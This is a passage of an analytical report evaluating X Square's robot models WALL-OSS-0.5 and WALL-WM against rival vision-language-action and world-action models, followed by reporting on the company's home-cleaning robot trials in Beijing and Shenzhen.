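Developers usually test a VLA after fine-tuning it for each task, which makes it hard to tell how much the pretraining contributed. X Square also tested WALL-OSS-0.5 straight after pretraining. A real robot attempted each of 17 tasks ten times. Evaluators gave it points for each step it completed, and it earned an average of 51.1% of the available points.

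| Task | Task in the pretraining data? | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks by colour | Yes | 100% |
| Sorting fruit | Yes | 96% |
| Stacking a ring on a pole | Yes | 86% |
| Pulling a rope tight | No | 82% |
| Putting a cup on a plate | Yes | 64% |
| Pouring beans | No | 60% |
| Putting toys in a basket | No | 58% |
| Pressing a light switch | Yes | 55% |
| Putting number cards in order | Yes | 54% |
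| Arranging flowers | Yes | 51% |
| Sorting packages | Yes | 48.5% |
| Wiping a table | No | 38% |
| Putting a lid on a pot | No | 30% |
| Feeding paper into a shredder | Yes | 18% |
| Folding towels | Yes | 10% |
| Setting a table | Yes | 9% |
| Plugging in a charger | Yes | 9% |

X Square calls all of these tests zero-shot because it did no fine-tuning. But the pretraining data included 12 of the tasks, so only the other five test whether the model can do something new, and even those may resemble tasks in the data's public recordings. The model averaged 53.6% on the five new tasks and 50.0% on the familiar ones, though X Square warns that the two groups may differ in difficulty. Both averages roughly doubled during pretraining, which suggests that the model learned skills it could reuse.

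Scoring above 80% on four tasks is a real achievement for a model without fine-tuning. But the robot did poorly at several jobs that resemble housework, including wiping a table, folding towels and setting a table. Scores on individual tasks also fluctuated during training, with block sorting falling from 87.5% to 51.5% between two checks and then rising to 96%. The robot attempted each task only ten times, so small differences in the results table mean little.

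### Task progress and finished tasks

Task progress is the share of a task's points that the robot earns, and a robot can earn most of them without finishing the task. For pouring beans, X Square gave two points for moving the basin, two for holding the bag above it, three for gripping the bottom of the bag and three for pouring. A robot that did everything except pour would score 70%. WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 60%, so it might not have poured the beans in any of its ten attempts. For block sorting, an average of 100% means that every attempt succeeded.

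X Square's result tables for real robots give only task progress, not the share of attempts completed. Wu and colleagues report both measures for Robbyant's model and several others, and the two can differ widely. Robbyant's model averaged 60.0% progress at packing tools into a box but never finished the job. On the same robot, π0.5 averaged 59.1% progress over nine tasks but completed only 32.2% of its attempts.

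Task progress is still useful to engineers, because a robot that fails at the last step needs different training from one that never finds the bag, even though both have a success rate of zero. A household cares much more about whether the job gets done. A robot can earn most of the points for putting away a glass even if it lets go too early at the shelf and breaks it.

### WALL-OSS-0.5 and π0.5

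X Square then fine-tuned WALL-OSS-0.5 and π0.5 on the same recordings, about 500 for each of 15 tasks. Ten tasks mainly tested handling, and five tested reasoning, such as matching objects or pressing buttons in the right order. WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 60.5% progress, compared with 43.0% for π0.5 and 33.4% for DreamZero, a model that predicts video as well as movement.

| Task | WALL-OSS-0.5 | π0.5 |
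|---|---|---|
| Sorting coloured blocks | 96% | 42% |
| Stacking a ring on a pole | 91% | 60% |
| Putting fruit in a basket | 86% | 94% |
| Putting a spoon in a bowl | 80% | 43% |
| Placing glasses on a rack | 66% | 87% |
| Putting items away in drawers | 52% | 7% |
| Pouring water | 25% | 19% |
| Packing a pencil case | 18.5% | 16% |
| Pressing buttons in order | 16% | 13% |

WALL-OSS-0.5's lead over π0.5 came almost entirely from the handling tasks, where it averaged 61.1% to π0.5's 35.0%. On the reasoning tasks, the two were nearly level, at 59.3% and 58.9%. Both models build on a pretrained VLM, so the comparison is between two ways of doing that and can't show whether it helps.

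X Square also ran the tests itself, on its own robots and with its own scoring rules. About 60% of the robot recordings in each round of WALL-OSS-0.5's pretraining came from X Square. These included recordings of ring stacking, a task on which the model scored 86% before any fine-tuning. π0.5 did not have this advantage and was about a year old. Physical Intelligence had already announced π0.7, but X Square did not include it in the comparison.

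The choice of robot can affect performance more than the choice of model. When Wu and colleagues tested π0.5 on nine tasks, its average progress was 59.1% on one type of robot and 27.4% on another. That difference of almost 32 points is much larger than the 17.5 points by which WALL-OSS-0.5 beat π0.5. The comparison between the two models is decent evidence that WALL-OSS-0.5 is the better starting point for someone who owns X Square's robots, but outsiders would need to test them on other robots to extend that conclusion.

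X Square also tested whether learning more tasks helps the model or causes interference. It fine-tuned one version on five tasks and another on those five plus 14 more. Average progress on the original five rose from 74.0% to 83.8%. About two-thirds of that gain came from package sorting, which rose from 50.8% to 82.75%, while putting a cup on a plate fell by a point. The extra tasks didn't cause general harm, but one large improvement is weak evidence that tasks help each other.

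### How much the model inherits

None of these experiments measures what WALL-OSS-0.5 gained from Qwen. Every version began with Qwen's trained parameters, including those X Square describes as trained "from scratch", in which only the action experts were new. Measuring how much of the 51.1% came from web knowledge would require a comparison with a matching network that started untrained.

Without fine-tuning, the model did best on the five tasks that depended most on understanding, such as sorting blocks and fruit, with an average score of 72.6%. It did worst on tasks that need precise contact, such as plugging in a charger. This pattern is consistent with Qwen helping the robot decide where things go but helping little with touch. But it could also be because picking up a block is easier than inserting a plug, and because four of the five understanding tasks were in the pretraining data.

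A model can also lose some of the knowledge it inherits. On a test of questions about everyday photographs, Qwen answered 59.2% correctly and WALL-OSS-0.5 only 44.2%. On a test of reasoning about scenes a robot might face, the score fell from 38.3% to 32.8%. The model improved at skills its new job requires, with its score rising from 9.0% to 30.8% for pointing to objects in a robot's camera view and from 4.0% to 15.0% for choosing a place to put something. Still, the loss of a quarter of the score on everyday photographs is hard to reconcile with the summary of the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, which says the model keeps its broad vision-language ability.

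This loss gives some support to X Square's case for Wall-B, because joint training from the start is meant to avoid this kind of damage. But the loss occurred even though WALL-OSS-0.5 was still trained on about 90 million examples that combined images and text. A small network may lack room for both web knowledge and robot skills, in which case one trained from scratch would face the same trade-off.

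Web knowledge also doesn't make a robot robust to small physical changes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to clean a stove, then moved the robot's starting position by up to 10 centimetres. Its success rate fell from 60.0% to 33.3%, with 15 attempts in each condition. The robot presumably still recognized the stove but needed a different path to reach it.

Which camp is right may depend on how much robot data a company has. For a company with 10,000 hours, building on a VLM looks like the only sensible choice, because the recordings can't teach a network what thousands of household objects are for. A company that has hundreds of times more data, and trains on web text and images at the same time, might do better starting with an untrained network. X Square may believe it has enough data to do this with Wall-B, but it hasn't disclosed how much it used.

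### Why these are not Wall-B's scores

Test results for WALL-OSS-0.5 may not apply to Wall-B, which is untested, even though the two models come from the same company and appeared a month apart. They differ in the feature under dispute, which is whether a model starts from a pretrained one. WALL-OSS-0.5 started from Qwen, while X Square says Wall-B started as an untrained network under its World Unified Model design. Wall-B may also be much larger and have been trained on far more recordings.

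WALL-OSS-0.5 has limits that Wall-B may not share. It has no memory of earlier camera images, so it can lose track of a long chore. It also controls each gripper with a single number, so it can't move the separate fingers of the hands that X Square builds. A larger model with memory and finger control might be much better at folding towels, but it might do worse if starting without a VLM left it less able to interpret requests.

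Wall-B and WALL-OSS-0.5 are easiest to confuse when it comes to flower arranging. A robot arranged flowers in a vase at the Wall-B launch in Beijing, and WALL-OSS-0.5 earned 51% of the points for a similar task. Neither result is evidence of how well the other model performs.

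## Whether predicting what happens next helps a robot act

A VLA such as WALL-OSS-0.5 chooses its movements without predicting what the room will look like afterwards. Some researchers think robots need to predict this. A VLM learns mostly from still images and text, from which it can learn that a cup belongs on a plate but very little about how a cup slides when a gripper nudges it. The rest has to be learned from robot recordings, which are scarce. *ZimaBlue* (2026), which describes a robot model pretrained on video, argues that VLAs may be able to work out what to do but often lack an explicit model of how their actions change the scene.

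The opposing view is that mapping images to movements is enough. A network can learn from recordings to slow the gripper near a cup without generating a video of the cup falling over. Skipping the video also reduces computation and lets the robot react faster, because generating video takes repeated passes through a large network.

*Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review from NVIDIA, which builds predictive robot models, gives three reasons to expect prediction to help. First, working out which movement connects two pictures is often easier than choosing a movement from one picture and an instruction. Second, video models have already learned to connect descriptions with visible changes. Third, web video is so plentiful that it may stop a network from memorizing its few robot recordings. The review calls these hypotheses that nobody had yet tested with clean, matched comparisons.

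NVIDIA also informally tested Veo 3.1, Google's video generator, by giving it one picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asking for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the actions were in the right order. But the lever never went fully down, the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm became a different robot. Veo could predict roughly what should happen, but not how that particular robot would do it.

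### How a world action model works

A world action model (WAM) predicts both what the cameras will see next and what the robot should do. Suppose o is the current camera view, l is the instruction and a is the next stretch of movement. A VLA learns p(a | o, l), the probability of each movement given the view and the instruction. Many WAMs bring in the future video, v:

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, l, v) dv

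For a robot asked to put a cup on a plate, p(v | o, l) describes which futures are plausible, such as the gripper closing around the handle or around the rim. p(a | o, l, v) describes which movements would bring about a given future. The integral sums over all possible futures, but a model usually generates one and acts on it.

Some WAMs generate the video first and then work out the movement from it, a step called inverse dynamics. Others generate video and movement together. A third design learns to predict video during training but doesn't generate it when the robot is working. All three usually start from a pretrained video generator, much as a VLA starts from a VLM. A developer could also train a WAM from scratch, so whether prediction helps and whether to start from a pretrained model are separate questions.

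### Why WALL-WM learns from events

X Square Robot (2026) announced an open-source WAM called WALL-WM on 29 May, five weeks after the Wall-B launch. Most robot models train on fixed-length slices of time. A one-second slice might begin halfway through a grasp and end with the cup in the air, while its caption is only "put the cup on the plate". The network has to infer which part of the task the slice shows.

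For WALL-WM, X Square instead split its recordings into events such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, cutting wherever the action changes. Each event has its own caption, so the words, video and movements cover the same stretch of time. The captions also record mistakes and corrections. If the gripper slips and the robot tries again, the second attempt gets its own caption instead of being included in "pick up the cup".

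The X Square paper *WALL WM* writes the prediction as p(V, a | V₀, s, c). Here V is the event's future video from all the cameras, and a is the movement of the robot's hands. The model predicts them from the current view V₀, the robot's body state s and the event's caption c. For long events, X Square left out the caption in up to 90% of training steps, so the model had to predict a plausible continuation from the view alone.

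The video part comes from Wan, a family of text-to-video models from Alibaba. X Square trained it further on events, added connections between the robot's camera views, and froze it. The company then trained a new network to produce movements. Each layer of this movement network takes input from the matching layer of the video network, but nothing passes the other way, so errors in movement can't damage what the video network has learned. For WALL-OSS-0.5, X Square had found it better to let errors in movement correct the inherited VLM. The best arrangement may depend on what the inherited model has already learned about motion.

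WALL-WM stops generating its video at step 45 of a 50-step process, and the movement network works from this unfinished prediction. X Square found that very noisy predictions might not match the event, while nearly finished ones gave the movement network too little useful structure. After the company compressed the model, the whole system ran ten times a second.

### Putting a cup on a plate

In event mode, a person or another AI model has to describe each event before WALL-WM can carry it out. X Square used a fine-tuned VLM with 9 billion parameters for this. Given the request to put the cup on the plate, the VLM might first write "reach for the cup". WALL-WM then predicts the video and movements for the whole reach, and the robot carries out the movements. The cameras take new pictures, and the VLM writes the next event, "grasp the handle". The process repeats for "lift the cup", "move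 it over the plate" and "lower it and let go".

The reach might take two seconds and the grasp half a second. If the cup slips out of the gripper, the next pictures show it on the table, and the VLM can trigger another grasp. But the robot finishes each event before WALL-WM processes a new picture, so if someone moves the cup during the reach, the gripper may miss it.

In unified mode, every prediction covers the same length of time, and the instruction can stay "put the cup on the plate" throughout. One action chunk might cover most of the reach, and the next might cover the end of the reach, the grasp and the start of the lift. A single picture can then be ambiguous, because a gripper closed around a cup on the plate may have just put it down or be about to pick it up. WALL-WM therefore also uses earlier frames, which would show the cup arriving if the robot had just put it down.

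The VLM can also help in this mode by summarizing the robot's progress as a short series of numbers. It computes these mostly in parallel because writing out its reasoning word by word would be slow. X Square trained it by having a small language model reconstruct the written reasoning from those numbers. The company concedes that fixed-length chunks may reach good results sooner when a robot has only a few set tasks and little training data.

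### How WALL-WM performed

X Square tested event mode on 18 tasks with a pair of tabletop arms. It compared WALL-WM with the VLA π0.5 and with two other WAMs, DreamZero and the first version of Robbyant's LingBot-VA. It also tested a version of WALL-WM trained only on recordings of the test tasks, without event pretraining. The scores are average task progress, so unfinished tasks earn partial credit.

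| Type of task | WALL-WM | No event pretraining | π0.5 | DreamZero | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday handling (7 tasks) | 75.9% | 63.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 29.7% |
| Reasoning (5) | 71.6% | 59.5% | 56.4% | 32.7% | 31.6% |
| Precise contact (2) | 32.0% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Cluttered table, changing instructions (4) | 53.8% | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% | Not tested |

WALL-WM has the highest average in every row. Its lead is impressive on the cluttered table, where the robot had to follow instructions in random order while objects for other tasks lay around it. WALL-WM scored 78% for pushing a cleaning cloth to the edge of the table, compared with 32% for π0.5. Event pretraining made almost no difference on tasks that need precise contact, such as inserting a cable.

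X Square doesn't say how many times each robot attempted each task, so the uncertainty in these scores is unknown. It acknowledges that WALL-WM had an advantage because much of its training data came from the company's own robots or from equipment designed to match them, and that the models weren't all tuned equally.

The results are weak evidence that predicting video made WALL-WM better. X Square didn't test a version with the prediction removed. WALL-WM also received instructions at each step from a 9-billion-parameter VLM, which probably explains much of its 64% score for pressing buttons in order. DreamZero and LingBot-VA predict video too, and both did worse than π0.5 on everyday handling and reasoning.

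X Square's ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, doesn't settle the question either. The company took a pretrained WALL-WM, removed the connections between camera views and made it use fixed-length chunks. Average progress fell from 71.6% to 32.6% on reasoning and from 53.8% to 22.0% on the cluttered table. The company made both changes at once, so the test measures only their combined effect. Oddly, the stripped-down model did much worse on reasoning than the version without event pretraining, which scored 59.5%, so event pretraining evidently isn't enough by itself.

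X Square didn't compare WALL-WM with its own VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, though that would have been more useful. Six handling tasks seem to appear in both models' reports: sorting blocks, stacking a ring, moving a spoon, placing glasses, pouring water and packing a pencil case. WALL-OSS-0.5 averaged 62.8% on them and WALL-WM 63.3%. π0.5 averaged 44.5% in one report and 47.8% in the other, so the two sets of tests were probably about equally hard. This rough comparison gives no sign that predicting video improved ordinary handling.

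X Square also tested the predicted videos themselves, using 200 tasks similar to the training data and 50 less familiar ones. WALL-WM scored 0.434 for the quality of physical interactions, a large gain over the original Wan2.2 model's 0.226, though Wan2.2 had not had X Square's training on robot data. The accuracy of the predicted paths barely changed, rising from 0.223 to 0.234, so a video can look physically sensible and still be a poor guide to exactly where the gripper should go.

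### Skipping the imagined future

The most direct way to find out whether prediction helps is to remove it from one model and keep everything else the same. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, did this with four models built on the same 5-billion-parameter version of Wan. Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training, but when the robot works it processes only the current view and goes straight to the movement. Its training loss adds the two kinds of error:

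L = L_act + λ · L_vid

L_act measures errors in movement, L_vid measures errors in the predicted video, and λ sets the weight of L_vid. During training, the movement part has no access to the future frames, so it doesn't learn to depend on them. Two other versions generate future frames while the robot works, and a fourth drops L_vid.

| Version | RoboTwin (simulated two-armed tasks) | LIBERO (simulated one-armed tasks) |
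|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM: video prediction in training only | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Generates video and movement together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Generates video, then movement | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction at all | 83.8% | 93.5% |

These success rates come from 100 attempts at each of about 50 RoboTwin tasks in each of two settings, and from 2,000 attempts in total on LIBERO. Learning to predict video clearly helped, but generating video at run time made little difference on average and could even do harm. In ordinary RoboTwin scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of attempts, compared with about 50% for the two versions that generated video first.

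Yuan and colleagues then trained the models on 60 hours of recordings of a real robot folding towels. The version trained without video prediction succeeded in only 10% of attempts, far less often than the others. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds to compute a movement, and the version that generated video first needed 810. But π0.5, which doesn't predict video and had much more robot pretraining, folded towels more reliably and faster than any of them. Enough robot data can evidently make up for a VLA's lack of video prediction, at least on a task it was trained on.

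### Unfamiliar scenes

Fast-WAM's tests closely resembled its training, but a home robot has to work in kitchens it has never seen. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained the Fast-WAM design on DROID, a dataset of 95,000 recordings of real robot arms, and then tested it in places the robot had never seen. They compared it with a model that first generated a prediction of what would happen next, using the same video model, dataset and size of movement network.

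| Model | Simulated tasks | Real-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM design | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Generates video, then movement | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| iWAM, a faster alternative | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | 65.0% | Not tested |

When asked to put three blocks in a bowl, the real robot with the Fast-WAM design placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never all three. The robot that predicted what would happen next placed all three in 85% of attempts. The Fast-WAM robot also picked up objects unrelated to the instruction, or stopped trying to pick up the right object after missing it once.

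Kapoor and colleagues argue that the video model can still predict a sensible future in a new room because it was trained on so much video. A movement network given this prediction only has to work out the movements that would produce that future. Without the prediction, the network has to choose a movement from an unfamiliar picture, and its robot training may not cover anything similar.

The team's own model, iWAM, is designed to keep this benefit without the delay. A video generator turns random noise into a video over many steps, and each pattern of noise leads to a particular future. The team trained a network to approximate the whole process in one step. The movement network uses the internal numbers from that step, so the robot doesn't have to wait for a finished video. During training, the team ran the process backwards from each recorded future to find the noise that would produce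 it, so the predicted future matched the recorded movement. When they used unrelated noise instead, the success rate in the DROID simulation fell below 3%.

iWAM took about a sixth as long as the model that generated a future first. Its five-point lead over that model on the real robot amounts to only three more successes in 60 attempts, so the two are effectively tied. *W2A* (2026) takes a different shortcut, using a video model as a teacher during training and then discarding it before the robot goes to work.

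The test used only six tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues had an interest in showing that the Fast-WAM design falls short. The low score of 9.2% might partly reflect poor tuning for the new dataset. On LIBERO-PRO, a simulation that changes objects, positions and instructions, the gap was much smaller (51.6% to 44.5%). The 65.0% for π0.5 also shows that a VLA can handle unfamiliar scenes fairly well without generating video.

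LingBot-VA 2.0, Robbyant's newer WAM, provides more evidence that prediction is useful in training. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added small networks that predict the video up to three chunks further ahead. In one RoboTwin test, a model with these networks needed 20,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that an otherwise identical model reached after 45,000. Engineers can remove the extra networks before the robot starts work.

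The same model also weakens the objection that prediction is too slow. LingBot-VA 2.0 predicts the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, and replaces its predicted view with the real camera view as soon as that arrives. Zhang and colleagues also cut the time to compute a chunk of 32 commands from 927 milliseconds to 142, enough for 225 commands a second, by generating it in fewer steps and running the network more efficiently.

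Learning to predict video therefore probably helps a robot act, especially when robot recordings are scarce. Predicting the future while acting seems to add little in familiar scenes but may add a great deal in unfamiliar ones, where a home robot has to work. So X Square's decision to include physical prediction in Wall-B is sensible. It is not known how accurate Wall-B's predictions are or how much they influence its movements.

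### Inheriting a video model or starting from scratch

The case for starting from scratch is that video generators such as Wan were built to make good-looking videos, so they preserve many visual details that don't matter to a robot. They also let each frame depend on later frames as well as earlier ones, but a robot has no later frames to use when it acts. Engineers can retrain a video generator to use only earlier frames, but Zhang and colleagues argue that doing so with scarce robot data may erase some of what it learned from the web. X Square makes a similar argument against building on a VLM.

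Robbyant therefore trained LingBot-VA 2.0's main network from scratch. The model has about 15 billion parameters but uses only about 2.5 billion of them at a time. It also learns about movement from ordinary web videos, which contain no robot commands. A separate network compares successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short code. These codes roughly represent movements, so the model needs fewer robot recordings.

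LingBot-VA 2.0's training concentrates first on generating images from text, then on video, and finally on video with movement. Some of each kind of training continues throughout so that the model doesn't forget the earlier material. Although the model is described as built from the ground up, Robbyant also relied on several pretrained models. One guided how LingBot-VA 2.0 represents images, another processes its instructions, and a fine-tuned vision-language model divides long chores into steps.

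LingBot-VA 2.0 completed 93.6% of RoboTwin attempts, compared with 92.2% for the original LingBot-VA, which started from Wan. The difference is small, and Robbyant also changed the network's design, the image encoder and the training data. Fast-WAM reached 91.8% by starting from Wan and training on the RoboTwin demonstrations, without broader robot pretraining. Zhang and colleagues report that LingBot-VA 2.0 also did best overall in four real-world tasks, after 20 demonstrations of each, but the models in that comparison also differ in more than one way.

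One of X Square Robot's experiments isolates the effect of the image encoder. The company trained two smaller models from scratch, one with Wan's encoder and one with its own. Success in the easier RoboTwin scenes was 78.0% with Wan's encoder and 86.6% with the new one. This is good evidence for designing an encoder around robots, but it can't show whether the main network should start untrained, because it did in both models.

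Nobody has yet shown that training a robot model from scratch works better than starting from a pretrained video model. LingBot-VA 2.0 shows that a robot model trained mostly from scratch can be excellent, which is some of the best outside support for X Square's plan for Wall-B. But starting from the video model Wan gives nearly the same RoboTwin score with much less training, and X Square did this for WALL-WM. Starting from a pretrained video model still looks like the better choice for a company without a vast collection of video and robot data.

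## What the robots have done in homes since

X Square has put robots into homes through two programmes. In the first, which began in March 2026, customers use 58.com to book a three-hour visit from a human cleaner and a robot. In the second, the X Family Member Program, which began in May, a robot stays with a family for up to a month. Reporters have watched the cleaning robots and timed some of their chores. The longer stays are closer to what Wang Qian promised at the Wall-B launch, but almost everything known about them comes from X Square.

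### A cleaner, a robot and an engineer

The cleaning service started in Shenzhen and reached Beijing on 21 April, the day of the Wall-B launch, according to Newsgd's *Chinese companies roll out human-robot home cleaning services*. The robot picks up rubbish, arranges shoes and toys, and changes bin bags, while a human cleaner does the kitchen, bathroom and bedrooms and deals with the customer.

This is a sensible way to divide the work because the cleaner can quickly fix the robot's mistakes, such as a shoe left in the wrong place. But the cleaner would leave the home clean even if the robot did nothing, so a satisfied customer is weak evidence that the robot is useful.

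In April, Wang told reporters that the visits hardly needed X Square staff on site any more. According to Zhao, he said a visit involved one cleaner and one robot, with the cleaner handling places the robot couldn't reach, such as those beyond a narrow passage. If the robot got stuck, it would signal an employee elsewhere, much as Baidu's driverless taxis do.

Later accounts don't match this description. In *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, an article for the Chinese news site Jiemian, Liang (梁, 2026) wrote that the cleaner, the robot and an engineer arrive together. Newsgd also reported that an engineer attends the visits, and reporters who saw the service in May met one each time. The engineer may be there mainly for safety and rarely touch the robot. But X Square was still sending an extra person to each of these homes after its chief executive had said this was largely unnecessary.

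### Six minutes for four books

Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, ordered a visit and reported on it in *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026). The wheeled robot was 1.6 metres tall, had two long arms, and came with a human safety supervisor. It took about six minutes to arrange four books neatly. At that rate, 100 books would take two and a half hours, most of the visit. The robot also seemed to have trouble responding when something unexpected happened.

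According to the service manual, the robot works in open areas such as living rooms, dining rooms and entryways, where it tidies tabletops, folds clothes, puts away shoes and arranges the sofa. It can't sweep, mop or clean awkward corners.

Hu also reported that the robot's movements could become shaky when the network connection was poor. A robot that computes all its movements on board shouldn't need a good connection to hold its arm steady, so probably either part of the model was running on a remote computer or a person was sometimes controlling the robot from a distance. Hu doesn't say which. A faster connection would fix the shaking if the model was running remotely, but if a person was sometimes in control, some of the work Hu saw wasn't the model's.

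AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit to a flat in Beijing, with a photograph dated 21 May. An engineer helped the robot, a Quanta X1 Pro, into the flat, where it used its cameras to look for things to tidy. While the cleaner, Lin Meiqiong, scrubbed the floor on her knees, the robot picked up rubbish and folded some clothes lying on a sofa.

The robot gripped a pair of trousers, raised its upper body to pull the fabric tight, laid the trousers flat and folded them neatly in half. This took several minutes, and AFP compared it to a child folding clothes for the first time. The robot still succeeded at a difficult task. Trousers change shape whenever a gripper moves them, and the robot had to find and straighten them before folding them.

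The customer, Tan Pei, works in advertising and had booked the robot to "see what it could do". She thought it was imperfect but had folded the trousers "quite well". Lin, who is 56, said it had "reduced the workload a bit", but added, "Compared with people, it's obviously still not quite there." Lin is better placed than most to judge, because she knows how long the work should take and had to finish whatever the robot didn't.

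Newsgd interviewed another cleaner, Lei Xiaoli, who had worked with a robot more than 20 times in Shenzhen. She said it could find by itself the areas that needed cleaning and was becoming more capable. Hers is one of the few accounts of how the robots have changed over time, though she may also have learned to work around the robot. She hoped it would learn to clean windows or carry heavy things, which are the parts of her job most likely to injure her.

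A Shenzhen customer, identified by the pseudonym Ge Landong, tested the robot by scattering household waste across his living room. He said it recognized everything from a banana peel to small chicken bones and put it all in the bin. This is more impressive than a stage demonstration because the customer chose the objects and where to put them. Ge also found the robot too bulky for tight spaces and said it could manage only simple tasks.

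Other accounts are less favorable but less direct. 金角财经's *149元请机器人上门保洁，自变量的野心藏不住了* (2026), a business column, cites people who tried the service and saw the robot "think" for several minutes over a single action at a desk. The robot also failed to find a shoe cabinet. The columnist estimated that it might need half an hour for what a cleaner does in a minute. Yicai's and AFP's observations don't support that ratio for every chore, since it would require a cleaner to fold a pair of trousers in under ten seconds, which few could do.

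Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, mention media reports of household robots that took more than ten minutes to fold one garment and sometimes spilled water when they grasped a mug, but they don't name the maker. They also mention a robot that took over five minutes to tidy four books. That account probably comes from the same Yicai visit, so these reports shouldn't count as separate evidence.

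*Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) quotes Yang Ning, a social media content creator in Beijing. She found watching a robot sort the shoes at her door "amazing", but thought the robot was inefficient and rather big for a small home. The article doesn't name the maker, but its description of a robot that sorts shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags beside a human cleaner fits X Square's service.

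Nearly everyone who watched the robots found them slow. That matters a great deal on a three-hour visit with an engineer standing by. It wouldn't matter much if a robot could work alone, because a family that is out all day doesn't care whether the books take six minutes or an hour.

X Square doesn't dispute the complaint. In a social media post on 15 April, the company said the robot moved more slowly than people and needed to adapt better to complicated homes. Four months later, in *机器人进家庭*, Wen (温沐夏, 2026) interviewed Gan Ruyi, a partner at X Square who leads its work on algorithms, for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Asked about customers who had found the robots slow and noisy, Gan said that the technology still had room to improve and that homes were complicated, because real users don't live according to a script.

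### What 149 yuan pays for

A three-hour visit costs 149 yuan, or about $22, though Yicai gave the price as 148. Hu noted that a regular cleaner on the same platform costs about the same, and Liang wrote that the 149 yuan corresponds to a complete visit by a human cleaner. Customers therefore pay little or nothing extra for the robot and its engineer.

A robot visit requires an engineer as well as a cleaner. Even if the engineer earned no more than the cleaner, labour would cost twice as much as on an ordinary visit, before counting the robot, its transport and its repairs. Somebody other than the customer has to pay the extra cost. Neither X Square nor 58.com seems to have said how they share it, but much of the money probably comes from X Square's investors.

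Start-ups often subsidize a new service, but the subsidy makes these bookings hard to interpret. They show that some people will let a robot into their home at no extra cost, but not that anyone would pay for its work. The supervisor on Yicai's visit said most customers were interested in robots, such as content creators who wanted to film one and parents who wanted their children to see one. These customers may not book again once they have seen the robot.

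X Square Robot's *Real Home Robot Maids Are Here* quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton, who makes the best argument for the arrangement. If a human does whatever the robot can't, a company can sell the service now and let the robot's share of the work grow from 70% to 90% and then 99%, while the customer gets a clean home throughout. This is a good plan for a robot that already does most of the job. X Square's robot doesn't clean the floors, kitchen or bathroom, so its share is probably far below 70%, though X Square hasn't published a figure. The plan also can't save labour until the engineer stops coming.

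### How many homes, and how many robots

On 28 May, Yicai, citing the supervisor, reported that the service had received more than 400 orders since it launched "last month". On 11 June, AFP reported that about 200 households had booked since March, which is about half Yicai's figure despite covering a longer period.

The two figures probably differ because the supervisor counted orders that were still waiting or that customers had cancelled, or because AFP received an older figure. Both could be right if many households ordered twice, but that seems unlikely when so many customers were merely curious. X Square doesn't appear to have published a count of completed visits, so the safest reading is that the service reached a few hundred homes at most by early June.

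The supervisor also told Yicai that X Square had dozens of robots in Beijing for the service. If it had only two dozen, all available from 21 April, 400 orders over the 37 days to Yicai's report would average about one visit per robot every two days. The average would be lower if there were more robots or if the order count included Shenzhen. Some robots may have arrived later or spent time under repair, but the figures don't suggest that the service was short of robots.

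Newsgd reported that X Square aimed to reach 1,000 units by 2026, presumably by the end of the year, and to expand to more cities. X Square's June release named only Beijing and Shenzhen as service locations. The latest public count seems to be the "dozens" in Beijing, and Phoenix wrote in September that the company had not yet reached volume production. X Square will probably miss the goal unless it has deployed hundreds of robots without announcing it. With one engineer for each robot, 1,000 robots working at once would also require 1,000 engineers.

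### Whether the cleaning robots now use Wall-B

Gasgoo reported that the cleaning robots still ran WALL-AS when X Square launched Wall-B. No later source clearly reports that the service changed models.

AFP's photograph predates 25 May, when the Wall-B robots were due, so the robot that folded the trousers was probably still running WALL-AS. Yicai's report came out on 28 May, but Hu doesn't say when the visit took place or which model the robot used, so the six minutes for four books shouldn't be treated as a Wall-B result. Picking up chicken bones for one of the service's early customers shouldn't be credited to Wall-B either.

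Huang's August article, *Guangdong-developed robotic housekeeper rolls out*, describes a "WALL-B robot" that folds clothes, cleans litter boxes, runs errands and walks pets. It then mentions the service that began in March, before X Square had announced Wall-B, without making clear whether the service uses this robot. Huang writes that users give the robot orders by voice or through a small app, but the engineer on AFP's visit had said that only future versions would respond to voice commands. The cleaning robots may have received a new model after AFP's visit, or Huang may be describing a different robot.

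X Square's English website suggests otherwise, since it still listed home services among the uses of WALL-A in October, when X Square Robot (2026) added its newest research item. That page may be out of date. A one-line statement from the company would settle which model its cleaning robots use, and since when.

### The X Family Member Program

Two days after the Wall-B launch, *X Square Robot recruiting families to trial their humanoid* (Li, 2026) reported that families could apply to trial the robot through a form on the company's website. The form asked whether they had a pet, how large the rooms were, how easy it was to move around and what they expected of the robot. X Square didn't reveal how it would choose families. The robots in the selected homes were to run Wall-B.

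These are reasonable questions to ask before putting a large robot in a family's home. But a company could use the answers to pick spacious homes with few obstacles and patient owners. A robot that did well in those homes might do much worse in a crowded flat with a cat, so any success rate from the programme would need to come with a description of the homes.

At the launch, Wang had described the kind of morning he wanted a robot to handle. Someone gets up at seven and can't find their slippers. Last night's dishes are in the sink, a child's backpack is on the floor, and the cat has knocked over a glass of water. He said no robot in the world could tidy all this up without remote control. A month in one home would be a good test of whether Wall-B could, because the mess would be different every day and nobody would have arranged it for a camera.

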